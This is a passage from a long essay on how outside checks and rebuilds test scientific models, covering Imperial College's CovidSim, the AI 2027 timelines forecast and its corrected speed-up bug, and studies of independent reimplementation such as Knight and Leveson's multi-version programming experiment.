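The similarity of the old and new figures partly answers the objection about versions. If the rewrite had removed a bug that drove the March figures, the new figures should have differed substantially, but most differed by less than 5%. More direct evidence comes from a team at research institutes in Amsterdam, London and Poznań, which obtained the original, unreleased program and reproduced Report 9's results exactly, though only on Microsoft's cloud computing service. The team could not get the same results on a Linux machine and did not investigate why.

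Together these results make it very unlikely that Imperial published figures its program had not produced, or that the rewrite hid a large change. The programmers could still have carried an error over from the old version into the new one. Outside scientists could have looked for such errors more easily if Imperial had released both versions.

### Re-runs, rewrites and other models

Press reports often confused re-running, re-coding and independent reimplementation. Eglen re-ran the simulation. Imperial and its helpers had re-coded it, so the programmers were not independent of the modellers, whereas Hayes was when he translated World3. Both Imperial and Cambridge called the public program a "reimplementation", which readers could easily have taken to mean that an outsider had written the model afresh.

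Critics blamed the Imperial model for a projection of far more deaths in Sweden than the country had. According to Ferguson's statement to the Inquiry, the projection came from a group at Uppsala University who had written their own simulation and used neither CovidSim's code nor its parameter files. He said their model was no more similar to Imperial's than at least six others of the same general type. If he is right, Sweden's death toll is evidence about some assumptions the two models shared, but not much evidence about CovidSim's programming.

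Imperial had several models. Lund University's *Model used to evaluate lockdowns was flawed* publicised a Swedish critique in *Nature* of a separate Imperial model, which estimated what lockdowns and other measures had achieved.

Imperial's spokesman told the Sunday Telegraph that groups with different models had all expected the epidemic to overwhelm the health service. Their agreement is good evidence against a decisive bug in any one program, but weaker evidence about the inputs, because modellers who start from the same early estimates tend to reach the same answer. The textbook formula above agrees with CovidSim for that reason.

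### Running it with the March inputs

Rice and colleagues tried to work out what policymakers could have learned from the model when they decided on the lockdown. They ran the public program with input files that Ferguson supplied, averaged ten runs, and essentially reproduced the tables in Report 9. One of them had supervised tests of the program before its release, and Ferguson gave them advice, so they were not complete outsiders. UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body, funded the work with a grant, and they reported that the funders had no say in the results.

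Rice and colleagues then compared the model with the deaths that followed. The model fitted the first wave best with an R0 between 3.0 and 3.5, higher than the maximum of 2.6 that Ferguson's team had tried. The epidemic also seemed to have started earlier than Report 9 assumed. They did not count the mismatch as a failure of the model, since nobody knew those values in early March, and they acknowledged that changing other inputs might also make the model fit the deaths.

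R0 affects how much time a government has. A rough formula for the early growth of an epidemic is

doubling time ≈ time between successive infections × ln 2 ÷ ln R0

Report 9 put the time between successive infections at 6.5 days. At that interval, cases double about every five days if R0 is 2.4 and about every three and a half days if it is 3.5. Rice and colleagues thought British cases might have been doubling every three days in early March. A reviewer that month could usefully have asked, without reading any code, which doubling time the hospital figures supported.

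### What the tables showed about schools

Few readers noticed that in Report 9, adding school and university closures to other measures could increase total deaths. With R0 at 2.4 and measures starting early, the combination of isolation, household quarantine and distancing for the over-70s cut deaths by 49%. Adding the closures reduced that cut to 29%, which is about 100,000 more deaths on a base of 510,000. Peak demand for critical care beds did fall slightly further with the closures, by 69% instead of 67%.

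Ferguson and colleagues published these percentages and explained in general terms that infections return when strong measures end, but they did not draw attention to the extra deaths. Rice and colleagues found the cause by breaking the epidemic down by wave and age group, which Report 9 had not done. In the simulation, closing schools suppresses the first wave and leaves more young people uninfected. These young people catch the virus when schools reopen. Many are still infectious when people over 70 start mixing again, and a third, deadlier wave follows.

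This depends on the scenario's assumptions that the measures last about three months and are not reintroduced, and that no vaccine arrives. A retired doctor made the first part of this point in a letter to the BMJ, *The study conclusions may be misleading*. The Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, published a similar worry that people would apply the finding on university closures to the second wave, then under way. The UK began vaccinating that December, so postponing infections was worth more than in the simulation.

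Rice and colleagues also found that the input file for this scenario did not close any universities, although Report 9 described the measure as closing three-quarters of them. They did not report how much this changed the simulated deaths. Someone could check every line of the program and miss this mismatch, because it is between the write-up and the inputs.

The finding also does not prove that anyone hid the result from the government. Imperial College London's *Summary indicative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 transmission* (2020), dated 2 March, gave the government's scientific advisers a table with separate columns for total deaths, total cases and peak demand for beds. Rice and colleagues nevertheless thought that advice on schools had concentrated on cases. In the model, the policy that saves the most lives is not the one that best protects hospitals,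 so its results could not determine which aim to put first.

### Varying the inputs

The Amsterdam, London and Poznań team also tested how much uncertain inputs could change the public program's results. CovidSim has 940 parameters, many of them irrelevant to COVID-19. With advice from Imperial, the team varied 60 of them and kept the 19 that mattered most. They then ran the program 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios.

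The three most influential parameters were how long an infected person takes to become infectious, how much social distancing reduces contact, and how long people with symptoms wait before isolating. Together they accounted for about half the variation in deaths in the stricter scenario and two-thirds in the looser one.

The team measured uncertainty as the standard deviation divided by the mean. This averaged about 20% for the inputs, but for projected deaths it was 61% in the stricter scenario and 39% in the looser one, so the program roughly tripled the uncertainty in the first and doubled it in the second. Compounding helps explain the increase. If each case causes 0.9 others, an epidemic shrinks to about an eighth of its size after 20 rounds of infection, whereas if each causes 1.1, it grows almost sevenfold.

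For the stricter scenario, Report 9 had projected 8,700 deaths over about two years. The average across the re-runs was nearly twice that, and a small share of runs gave five or six times as many. Actual deaths exceeded even this range. Ferguson's team had not claimed that their scenarios would match the coming months, and none of them represented the real lockdown. But a minister who saw only the figure of 8,700 would have had little idea that the model could easily produce one twice as high.

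The exercise has its own limits. The team based the range for each input partly on expert opinion, and they kept R0 fixed within each scenario, although the Edinburgh group had found that R0 was one of the inputs that most needed changing. They also did not vary the model's structure.

### Suspicions of motive

The choices in Report 9 err in both directions. Many of the hostile reviewers thought that the lockdown was an overreaction, and would have expected a slanted model to exaggerate the deaths. But the report's R0 was too low, its epidemic started too late, and its death toll left out the effect of overwhelmed hospitals, all of which made the outlook seem milder. On the other hand, the 510,000 figure was based on the assumption that frightened people would carry on as normal. The team also described their assumptions about each measure as largely pessimistic, and pessimism about mild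 measures favours stricter ones.

Leaving out the economic and social costs of lockdown was probably the choice that most favoured it. Ferguson and colleagues stated the omission openly and warned that the costs would be enormous. A reviewer could fairly argue that a comparison of policies should include them, but the omission is poor evidence of a hidden purpose. Kirby (2023), in *Neil Ferguson denies stepping over the line when advising Government in pandemic*, reported that Ferguson told the Inquiry he had not crossed from advice into advocacy.

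The critics also had motives. Denim's review ended by suggesting that "all academic epidemiology be defunded" and the work left to insurers, in a passage reproduced by the forum user (=_=) (2020). Imperial dismissed "partisan reviews" by "ideologically motivated commentators". Whether the program worked did not depend on either side's politics, and the fault the Edinburgh researchers reported was real.

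Sunetra Gupta, an Oxford epidemiologist and one of the fiercest opponents of Imperial's projections, did challenge the model's inputs. She wrote in the same issue of the Sunday Telegraph that the early data also fitted a fatality ratio as low as 0.01%, if the virus had arrived a month earlier and infected over half the population by 23 March. That ratio would have reduced the projected deaths by a factor of 90, so her challenge was far more consequential than any complaint about comments or file sizes. It was also easier to test. At 0.01%, infecting everyone in Great Britain would cause 6,500 deaths, but the Edinburgh group put the toll at about 15,600 by 9 April. Antibody surveys in June found signs of past infection in about 5% of people, far below half, though such surveys may have missed some cases.

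### What the Inquiry has examined

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has published Ferguson's statement and *INQ000228786* (2025), a set of emails about modelling code between Ferguson, other modellers and the government's chief scientific adviser in the week before Report 9. Some observers wanted harder questions at Ferguson's hearing. Simmons's *The Covid inquiry asked the wrong questions of Neil Ferguson* contrasts it with the hearing of Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist who called lockdown disproportionate and blamed the government more than the modellers.

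The main conclusion of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decisions was that the four UK governments had often done "too little, too late", as its chair put it in *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025). The report also stated that locking down a week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives, a figure that came from modelling by Ferguson's team, according to *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026). Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two academics critical of the Inquiry, objected that it had presented a speculative result as historical fact. Re-running the code could not have tested this objection, because it concerned how the Inquiry used the model.

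## Outside critics and the AI 2027 timelines model

Unlike World3 and CovidSim, AI 2027 published its code online with its forecast, and it offered to pay people for criticism. Two outsiders took up the offer, and the resulting corrections moved one version of the forecast by more than two years. The main disagreement, over the shape of a single curve, remains unresolved.

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story of AI becoming superintelligent. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025, and almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. In the story, a company has a "superhuman coder" by March 2027, and AI research then speeds up sharply. The argument for the March 2027 date was in a supplement with its own simulation program.

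### Two routes to a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defined a superhuman coder as an AI system that would let a company use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The paper estimated the arrival date in two ways.

The time-horizon method extends METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, but uses an 80% success rate instead of 50%. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. Both set the current doubling time at 4.5 months, between METR's long-run figure of about 7 months and its recent figure of 3.5 months.

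They also had to decide whether the doubling time would change. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would stay the same (exponential growth), 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before (superexponential growth), and 10% that each would take 10% longer. The method then adds about four months for AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better systems in-house than they sell.

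The benchmarks-and-gaps method starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best humans on five of the tasks, then how long it would take to get from there to doing the real job. The gaps between the two include handling longer projects, huge codebases and vague instructions. Lifland's central estimates for these gaps add up to about 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress. Estimates for the same gaps by professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch add up to about 75 months.

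Both methods then shorten the forecast time to a superhuman coder, on the assumption that AI will speed up AI research. Half of progress is assumed to come from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and only the algorithmic half speeds up. Lifland assumed that algorithmic progress would run at 1.1 times its unaided speed in 2025 and 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives.

Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027 by the first method and December 2028 by the second, which he trusted more. His overall median was 2030, because he expected that factors the models left out would mostly cause delay. FutureSearch's overall median was 2033. 2027 was among the most likely single years in every version of the model, but none of these forecasters thought, all things considered, that a superhuman coder would probably exist by the end of that year.

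### Reviewers before and after publication

The AI 2027 team said that hundreds of people, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, had reviewed the text before publication. Some saw only parts of it, according to titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). FutureSearch was more closely involved, but its forecasters worked within the team's framework and changed only the inputs. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, FutureSearch warned that forecasting inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

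The supplement contained almost no equations, so readers of a draft could question the story or the inputs but could not check the calculation without opening the program. An error in the program remained after this round of review.

The bounty worked better. Peter Johnson sent in criticisms within weeks, and Lifland revised the model in response. He dated the new version 7 May but published it in June, and he credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring every change. The largest change concerned diminishing returns. The April program assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, progress would stay twice as fast indefinitely. The new version takes from Davidson's earlier takeoff model the assumption that each doubling of the total research effort to date yields the same amount of progress, so each further gain takes more work. That change alone delayed the median date in the time-horizon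 method by 13 months.

The second critic, titotal, is a pseudonymous computational physicist who had planned to ignore AI 2027 but changed their mind as it kept spreading. They read the roughly 300-line program in their spare time and published their findings on 19 June. Lifland answered questions and checked the draft for factual errors, but he had not chosen the reviewer and had no control over publication.

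### Deriving the missing equation

The supplement described the superexponential curve in one sentence, which said that each successive doubling takes 10% less time. titotal turned this into an equation. Call the first doubling time T0, the starting horizon H0, and the fraction by which each doubling shortens α. The time needed for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

t = T0 × [1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + … + (1 − α)^(n − 1)] = (T0 ÷ α) × [1 − (1 − α)^n]

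Solving for n, and using the fact that n doublings multiply the horizon by 2^n, gives

H(t) = H0 × (1 − αt ÷ T0)^(ln 2 ÷ ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative, about −6.6 when α is 0.1, so as t approaches T0 ÷ α, the bracket shrinks to zero and the horizon goes to infinity. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and α at 0.1, this happens after 45 months. Beyond that point the equation gives meaningless complex numbers.

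Going from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours takes 16.3 doublings. The table shows how long that takes for different values of α, without accounting for AI speeding up research.

| Shortening per doubling | Months from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours | Months until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | Never |
| 5% | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 28 | 30 |

The modelers did not explain why they chose 10%. In April they used it in every superexponential run, although they varied most of the other inputs. Johnson had already got them to vary the figure in the May version.

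The curve is also oddly insensitive to its starting point. Starting it at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes adds nearly 36 doublings, but the curve still reaches 20,000 hours in about 45 months instead of 37. On an exponential curve, the same change would add more than 13 years. A Reddit user, mambo-12345, tried the nanosecond start in the full simulation, which includes the other growth patterns. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

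AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from December 2025, argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. It holds that the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so a system with a 15-nanosecond horizon should be far back on the slow part of the curve. This is a good answer. If the curve is extended backward in this way, going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes would take about 160 years. But the reply does not justify the value of α, which matters far more over the range the forecast covers.

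### Running the model backward

Suppose f is the fraction of the way from the AI of 2025 to a superhuman coder. With Lifland's numbers, the program calculated the speed of algorithmic progress as

1.1 × (8.5 ÷ 1.1)^f

titotal ran the simulation into the past by making progress negative. For 2022 it gave a research speed of about 0.6, which would mean that having AI tools made research slower than having none. It also implied that AI had sped up research by well over half since 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate in the supplement was 3% to 30%.

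To titotal this showed that the makers had picked a bad equation. The AI Futures Project later called it a bug. Lifland had meant the program to apply the exponential growth only to the extra speed that AI provides:

1 + 0.1 × (7.5 ÷ 0.1)^f

Both formulas start at 1.1 and end at 8.5. Halfway along, the first gives 3.06 and the second 1.87. With the computing half of progress averaged in, the program calculated that AI would be advancing about twice as fast at the halfway point as in 2024, whereas Lifland intended about 1.4 times as fast. The second formula also never falls below 1 when extended back in time.

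An outsider could not have known for certain that this was a mistake, because the supplement did not spell out the formula. Lifland's best evidence of his intention was that an early version of the code stored the speed-ups with the 1 already subtracted. If he had insisted that he meant the first formula, titotal could have argued strongly against it as a judgement call but could not have proved that it was a mistake.

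The model's makers had never run it backward themselves, and said they would have found the bug if they had. To test the repaired version, they collected six people's estimates of how much AI had sped up research in the past before looking at the formula's output. The estimates roughly matched the output, though most of the six worked on the project or had been trained by it.

### The unused benchmark fit and the public graph

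The supplement showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, which predicted that AI would reach top human level in 2026. titotal searched the program for this fit but did not find it. The simulation used dates from the forecasters' own estimates, and Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The fit also depended on a guess that scores would level off at around 2.0. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the curve levelled off near the scores AI had already reached, below the required 1.5.

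Lifland replied in a comment that a ceiling of about 0.5 made no sense when METR's reference solutions scored 1.0. He was right that nobody should believe such a fit, but it also shows how little the scores constrained the date. The model's makers agreed that they should have said more clearly that the fit only informed their estimates, and they later dropped RE-Bench from the model. titotal also made a mistake by first writing that the supplement left out the dates, which were in a table, and withdrew the accusation of a falsehood.

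The best-known graph from AI 2027 did not come from the model either. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the simulation used 10%. Two members of the project had nevertheless cited new AI results that fell on the graph's curve as weak evidence for their forecast. Months after the critique, the makers also found a bug that made the graph climb too fast in 2025.

The AI Futures Project apologised, but argued that the mix-up had understated its case. The graph's curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so results that only matched the graph were ahead of the model. This argument is correct, so the graph did not exaggerate the support for an early date. The project conceded that the results were mostly evidence about how fast horizons were doubling, and provided little evidence about whether growth was superexponential.

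### How far the forecast moved

Lifland measured most of the changes one at a time, so the effects below do not add up exactly to the total.

| Change to the time-horizon method | Who prompted it | Effect on Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research | Johnson | 13 months later |
| Correcting the speed-up formula | titotal | 9 months later |
| Superexponential growth more likely to begin at longer horizons | Johnson | 5 months later |
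| Varying software's share of progress | Johnson | 3 months later |
| Varying the 10% shortening | Johnson | 1 month later |
| Raising software's share from 50% to 55% | Johnson | 1 month earlier |

A set of changes to the AI 2027 timelines model moved its median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, though two of the changes had no effect on the median. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Johnson's suggestions account for 18 of the 27 months, although titotal's critique got far more attention. The project paid Johnson and titotal $500 each.

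On the day the critique appeared, Lifland commented that its arguments were not strong enough to move the team's overall median significantly. He later added a note saying that they might. In July he moved his own overall median for artificial general intelligence from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The makers kept one conclusion from that first comment, that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility, which a 30% chance supports.

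Nearly every correction made the date later, which a reviewer might take as a sign of motivated choices, and the makers did want to show readers why 2027 was plausible. But Lifland's overall forecast was later than both of his models, and he had moved it earlier in December 2024 because early versions of the model gave earlier dates than he expected. He would not have been surprised if he had been tuning the model to confirm his own view. The critics were also probably looking mainly for reasons why the date was too early. Lifland has said that he was working up to a deadline, and a rushed team that didn't test its model against the past could easily make these mistakes without wanting a particular answer.

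Small errors in the same direction continued. In a footnote to the December reply, the makers calculated the doubling time implied by GPT-5's 26-minute horizon. Counting from their own publication date, they got about 4 months, in line with the faster recent trend. However, they had counted 3.2 months between 1 April and 7 August. The correct gap, about 4.2 months, would give a doubling time of 5.3 months. The same footnote also gave the less favourable figure of 7 months, counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

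### Whether growth is superexponential

The critics got no concession on superexponential growth itself. By December the makers thought that they should have given it *more* than 45%.

Their main argument starts from METR's definition, which measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. Suppose AI eventually becomes better than the best human programmers at every coding task, however long. Then its success rate doesn't drop below 80% at any task length, so its horizon is infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. METR's researchers had made the same argument.

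One objection is that even a superhuman system might keep making fatal mistakes on sufficiently long tasks. Lifland answered by imagining human programmers working 100 times as fast. They could make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one, and if they could recognise a success, even a 2% chance on each independent attempt would give them an 87% chance of at least one success.

He also argues that the later doublings would be easier because of the skills they require. Very long projects depend on planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes, which help with almost any long project, whereas short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge. An AI that improves at planning should therefore improve at all long tasks at once.

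titotal thought the reverse was at least as likely for systems that learn from examples, since the internet has many more tutorials for week-long jobs than for year-long ones. An infinite horizon also seemed absurd to titotal, because a human given an unimaginable number of years could accomplish a great deal. This second objection is weaker, because the makers were comparing AI with humans and not claiming that it could do everything.

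The argument that time horizons will become infinite is sound if AI will one day surpass humans at coding tasks of every length, but it does not show when growth will become faster than exponential. Horizons could grow exponentially until well past the level a superhuman coder needs, and the forecast would then follow the 73-month row of the table. The model's makers accepted that this was conceivable but thought such a late, sudden change unlikely. Fithian found that an early tenfold increase in task length was easier for AI than a later one, which also counts against a curve on which every doubling is easier than the last, at least for short tasks.

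The past data don't show which curve is right. titotal fitted two of them, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points, and they matched about equally well. The model makers' superexponential curve reaches infinity before 2030, while the other gives a horizon of a few months at that date. The makers liked this demonstration and said it would have suited their own blog.

Because there was so little data, Lifland tried to avoid choosing the answer he wanted. He estimated how hard it would be to go from 1 hour to 4 hours, from 1 week to 4 weeks, and from 1 year to 4 years, without knowing how his answers would affect the model. The first comparison between these estimates implied that each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before, and the second implied 30% less. He chose 8% for the next model because 30% fit the past badly. This method makes a motivated choice less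 likely, but the estimates are still one programmer's intuitions.

### Whether to publish a shaky model

titotal objected less to the makers' building a rough model than to people making life decisions on the strength of it. In physics, titotal wrote, a model needs either a strong theoretical basis or a successful test against data before anyone acts on its predictions, and this one had neither. The critique recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty, and offered no rival forecast.

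The AI Futures Project replied that nobody can avoid having a forecast. Someone who goes to law school takes on a large expense now for a benefit spread over decades. If they refuse to think about when AI might do lawyers' work, they are in effect assuming that it is far off. The project therefore preferred a flawed explicit model plus intuition to intuition alone, partly because critics can only find bugs in a published calculation. It also pointed out that "extreme uncertainty" is not a neutral guide, because someone who gives equal chances to each of the next thousand years should act very differently from someone who gives some weight to what AI companies' own researchers expect.

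One reply under titotal's post argued that a model can be worse than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's repeated projections that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. Another commenter suggested using many models, including some in which progress stalls, and giving the AI 2027 model little weight. That advice seems to fit the evidence best. It meets the need for a forecast without treating the best available model as a good one.

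The word "bad" in the critique's title caused a smaller quarrel. Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thanked titotal for the substance but thought the word unnecessary. The model's makers also rejected it, while admitting "a few outright errors". In December they added a disclaimer to the supplement, stating that the forecast relied substantially on intuition.

### The successor model

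AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old model at the end of December. Several of its features address the critics' objections. The simulation begins in 2012, so readers can compare its early years with what actually happened, and they can change the inputs on a web page. The new model has no RE-Bench stage and treats diminishing returns more carefully.

In the makers' rebuilt model, the median date for a superhuman coder was about five years later than in the April time-horizon model. To explain the difference, they compared the two models using the central value of every input and assuming superexponential growth in both. On those settings, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two years of the shift came from a smaller boost from AI before the superhuman coder arrives, partly because the April model had the bug and lacked diminishing returns. New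 estimates of the inputs, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the computing power needed for experiments each added about a year. The rebuild moved the date further than the bounty had, although it built on what the bounty found.

Several newspapers made the change of mind look even larger, as the AI Futures Project complained, by comparing the old *most likely* year, 2027, with the new model's output at central input values. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median forecast for general AI from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland moved his from 2031 to 2035.

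The choice of curve still mattered more than the bug. Kokotajlo reported that in the new model, switching from superexponential to exponential growth, with his other inputs unchanged, moved the forecast for the automation of coding five years later, to 2034. If he also assumed that horizons would keep doubling every four months, as they had recently, the forecast was 2030.

### Forecasts and progress in 2026

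The forecasts then got shorter again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is somewhat easier to reach than the superhuman coder. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

By the middle of the year the makers had accepted much of the case against relying on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) described "huge weaknesses" in the method, since nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs and forecasters disagree strongly about the curve. The model now also uses AI companies' revenue and, with the most weight, "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

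months to wait = months per doubling × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift needed at 20, which gives a wait of about 21 months. But estimates of present uplift ranged from 1.04, in a METR study that METR thought was biased downward, to 4, in a survey of Anthropic's staff. The lower estimate gives a wait of 44 months and the higher one 13 months. The new method depends less on the shape of the curve, but it relies on present uplift, which is hard to measure.

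Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he estimated the inputs to all three himself. The model's makers acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, although Lifland did see the simple uplift model's output before setting his own inputs.

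Lifland considered the new model much better tested than the old one. Outsiders influenced some of its inputs. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, supplied a private estimate of how much AI speeds up research, and tests by P-Zero Research led Lifland to raise his estimate of how quickly AI is getting better at choosing experiments. Neither contribution was a check of the code like titotal's. The same update reported that the model had until recently left out the time needed to retrain AI systems with new methods, which made very fast progress after the automated coder look too likely.

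The AI 2027 team also compared its scenario with events and judged that AI was advancing at 70% to 90% of the pace it described. At 75%, they calculated, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. That is closer to the April 2025 model's median of August 2027 than to the corrected median of November 2029, even allowing for the automated coder being an easier milestone than the one the model forecast. If it does arrive then, the bug will still have been an error, and correcting it made the program do what Lifland intended. But the old errors may have been offsetting others that made the forecast too slow.

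There may never be a clear test of the time-horizon forecast itself. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on some software tasks that take humans years or decades, if the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the same systems would manage only tasks that take hours or days. Lifland's ten-year threshold could therefore be close or very far away, depending on which tasks and what success rate a forecaster uses.

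## Studies of how often independent rebuilds succeed

titotal found the speed-up bug in AI 2027 by experimenting with the makers' program. Someone who had only the written supplement would have had to guess the speed-up formula, and might have guessed the one Lifland intended. The two programs would then have disagreed, and the bug could have come to light before publication.

The usefulness of independent rebuilds depends on how often people can write a working model from its description and how often two programmers make the same mistake. Researchers have counted both, though mostly outside forecasting.

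### Four obesity models

Health economists build models that project patients' costs and health over decades to help health services decide which treatments are worth paying for. In *Replication of Published Health Economic Obesity Models* (2021), Schwander, Nuijten and colleagues narrowed 87 published obesity models to the four that met an expert panel's minimum standards and covered British adults. One modeller then rebuilt these four from the papers and their appendices.

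The main output of each model is the price of an extra quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which is a year in full health or its equivalent:

cost per QALY gained = (cost with treatment − cost without) ÷ (QALYs with treatment − QALYs without)

Schwander and colleagues applied six definitions of success, ranging from identical output to the same overall conclusion. All four rebuilds met the loosest definition, because every treatment still cost less than £20,000 per QALY gained. Three of the four succeeded when the team weighed all six definitions together. Costs in the rebuilt models were between 3.9% lower and 16.1% higher than in the originals, and QALYs were between 3.7% lower and 2.1% higher.

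The cost per QALY gained was much harder to match, because it is a ratio of two small differences. Suppose a treatment raises a patient's lifetime costs from £10,000 to £10,300 and adds 0.03 QALYs, or £10,000 per QALY. If a rebuild puts the cost with treatment 1% higher, the cost per QALY rises by a third, to about £13,400. A trivial gap can also look large as a percentage. In one comparison, the original model showed a saving of £10 over 40 years and the rebuild showed £21, a deviation of 110%.

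All four models could be rebuilt, but each rebuild required guesses about missing details. Three of the papers reported how uncertain inputs affected the result, but none of these gave enough information to repeat that analysis. Two papers did not properly identify the life tables behind their death rates. The rebuild that matched its original least closely was of a model whose regression equations were published without an explanation of how to apply them.

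*Replicability of simulation studies for the investigation of statistical methods* calls this freedom to fill gaps "replicator degrees of freedom". A rebuilder who can see the published results may fill the gaps in whatever way reproduces them. The two obesity models with the closest matches were the two whose papers reported intermediate results, such as how many patients developed each disease. Schwander and colleagues found these figures very helpful for choosing assumptions.

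Industry grants funded both of those models, one assessing a weight-loss drug and the other a commercial weight-loss programme. The close match is good evidence that the papers described the calculations properly, but it does not show whether the makers chose assumptions that favoured the product, because the rebuilder used the same assumptions.

Three successes out of four are statistically compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%, and the panel's standards probably favoured well-documented models. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger set of attempts in machine learning, in which Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers without using their authors' code and succeeded with 162, or 64%.

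Attempts to reproduce a paper's results can fail even when the code is available. *Reproducible analytical pipelines for healthcare discrete‑event simulation* cites a political science journal's check of 24 papers. Only four had code that ran easily without error, and 58% gave results that differed from the published ones.

### Programs that fail together

A match between a rebuild and the original is weaker evidence that both are correct if the two programs are prone to the same errors. Engineers once hoped to make critical software safer by commissioning several versions from separate programmers and using the output that most versions agreed on. This plan assumes that the versions fail independently, which Knight and Leveson tested in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

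Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference version.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were each right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together.

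About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when the computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the shared failures partly to an ambiguous specification. Knight and Leveson themselves thought the common faults arose because the students found the same parts of the problem hard. In their view, none came from the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment. Few published models have descriptions tested so carefully, so people who rebuild them could easily share misreadings as well.

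A small calculation shows how much this weakens a rebuild. Suppose that the original program and the rebuild are each wrong in 1% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one case in 10,000. The original makes 100 errors in those 10,000 cases, and comparing the programs reveals 99 of them. Now suppose that half of each program's errors come from a misreading they share. Both are then wrong in about 50 cases out of 10,000, and the comparison could miss half of the original's errors.

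The real loss may be smaller, because two programs can both be wrong and still disagree. Two wrong programs are more likely to disagree when the output is a number, as in most forecasts, than when it is a yes or no.

### Seismic packages on the same data

Commercial modellers differ greatly from students writing a few hundred lines of code each. In *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?*, Hatton and Roberts (1994) compared the output of nine large commercial packages on the same input. Separate companies had written the packages to carry out the same mathematics for processing seismic data, the recordings of vibrations that geologists use to map underground rock.

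The packages' results differed by an average of about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code. The differences were not random, so averaging the results would not have reliably removed them. Hatton and Roberts reported obvious flaws to the developers to try to reduce the differences. They also noted that the industry's quality control was better than average.

At that rate, two independent versions of a program as long as CovidSim, about 15,000 lines, would differ by roughly 4%. Nobody has shown that the rate holds for epidemic models, and because it is an average, it can't be used to predict the effect of a particular error. For AI 2027's 300-line program, the rate would imply a difference of less than 0.1%, but one wrong formula in that program moved the median by nine months.

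### Rewriting NASA's temperature record

Clear Climate Code was a successful rebuild of GISTEMP, the program that NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies uses to estimate global surface temperatures from weather records. NASA released the mostly Fortran program in September 2007, after critics disputed how the institute derived its figures. Nick Barnes, David Jones and others then rewrote it in Python so that interested members of the public could read it.

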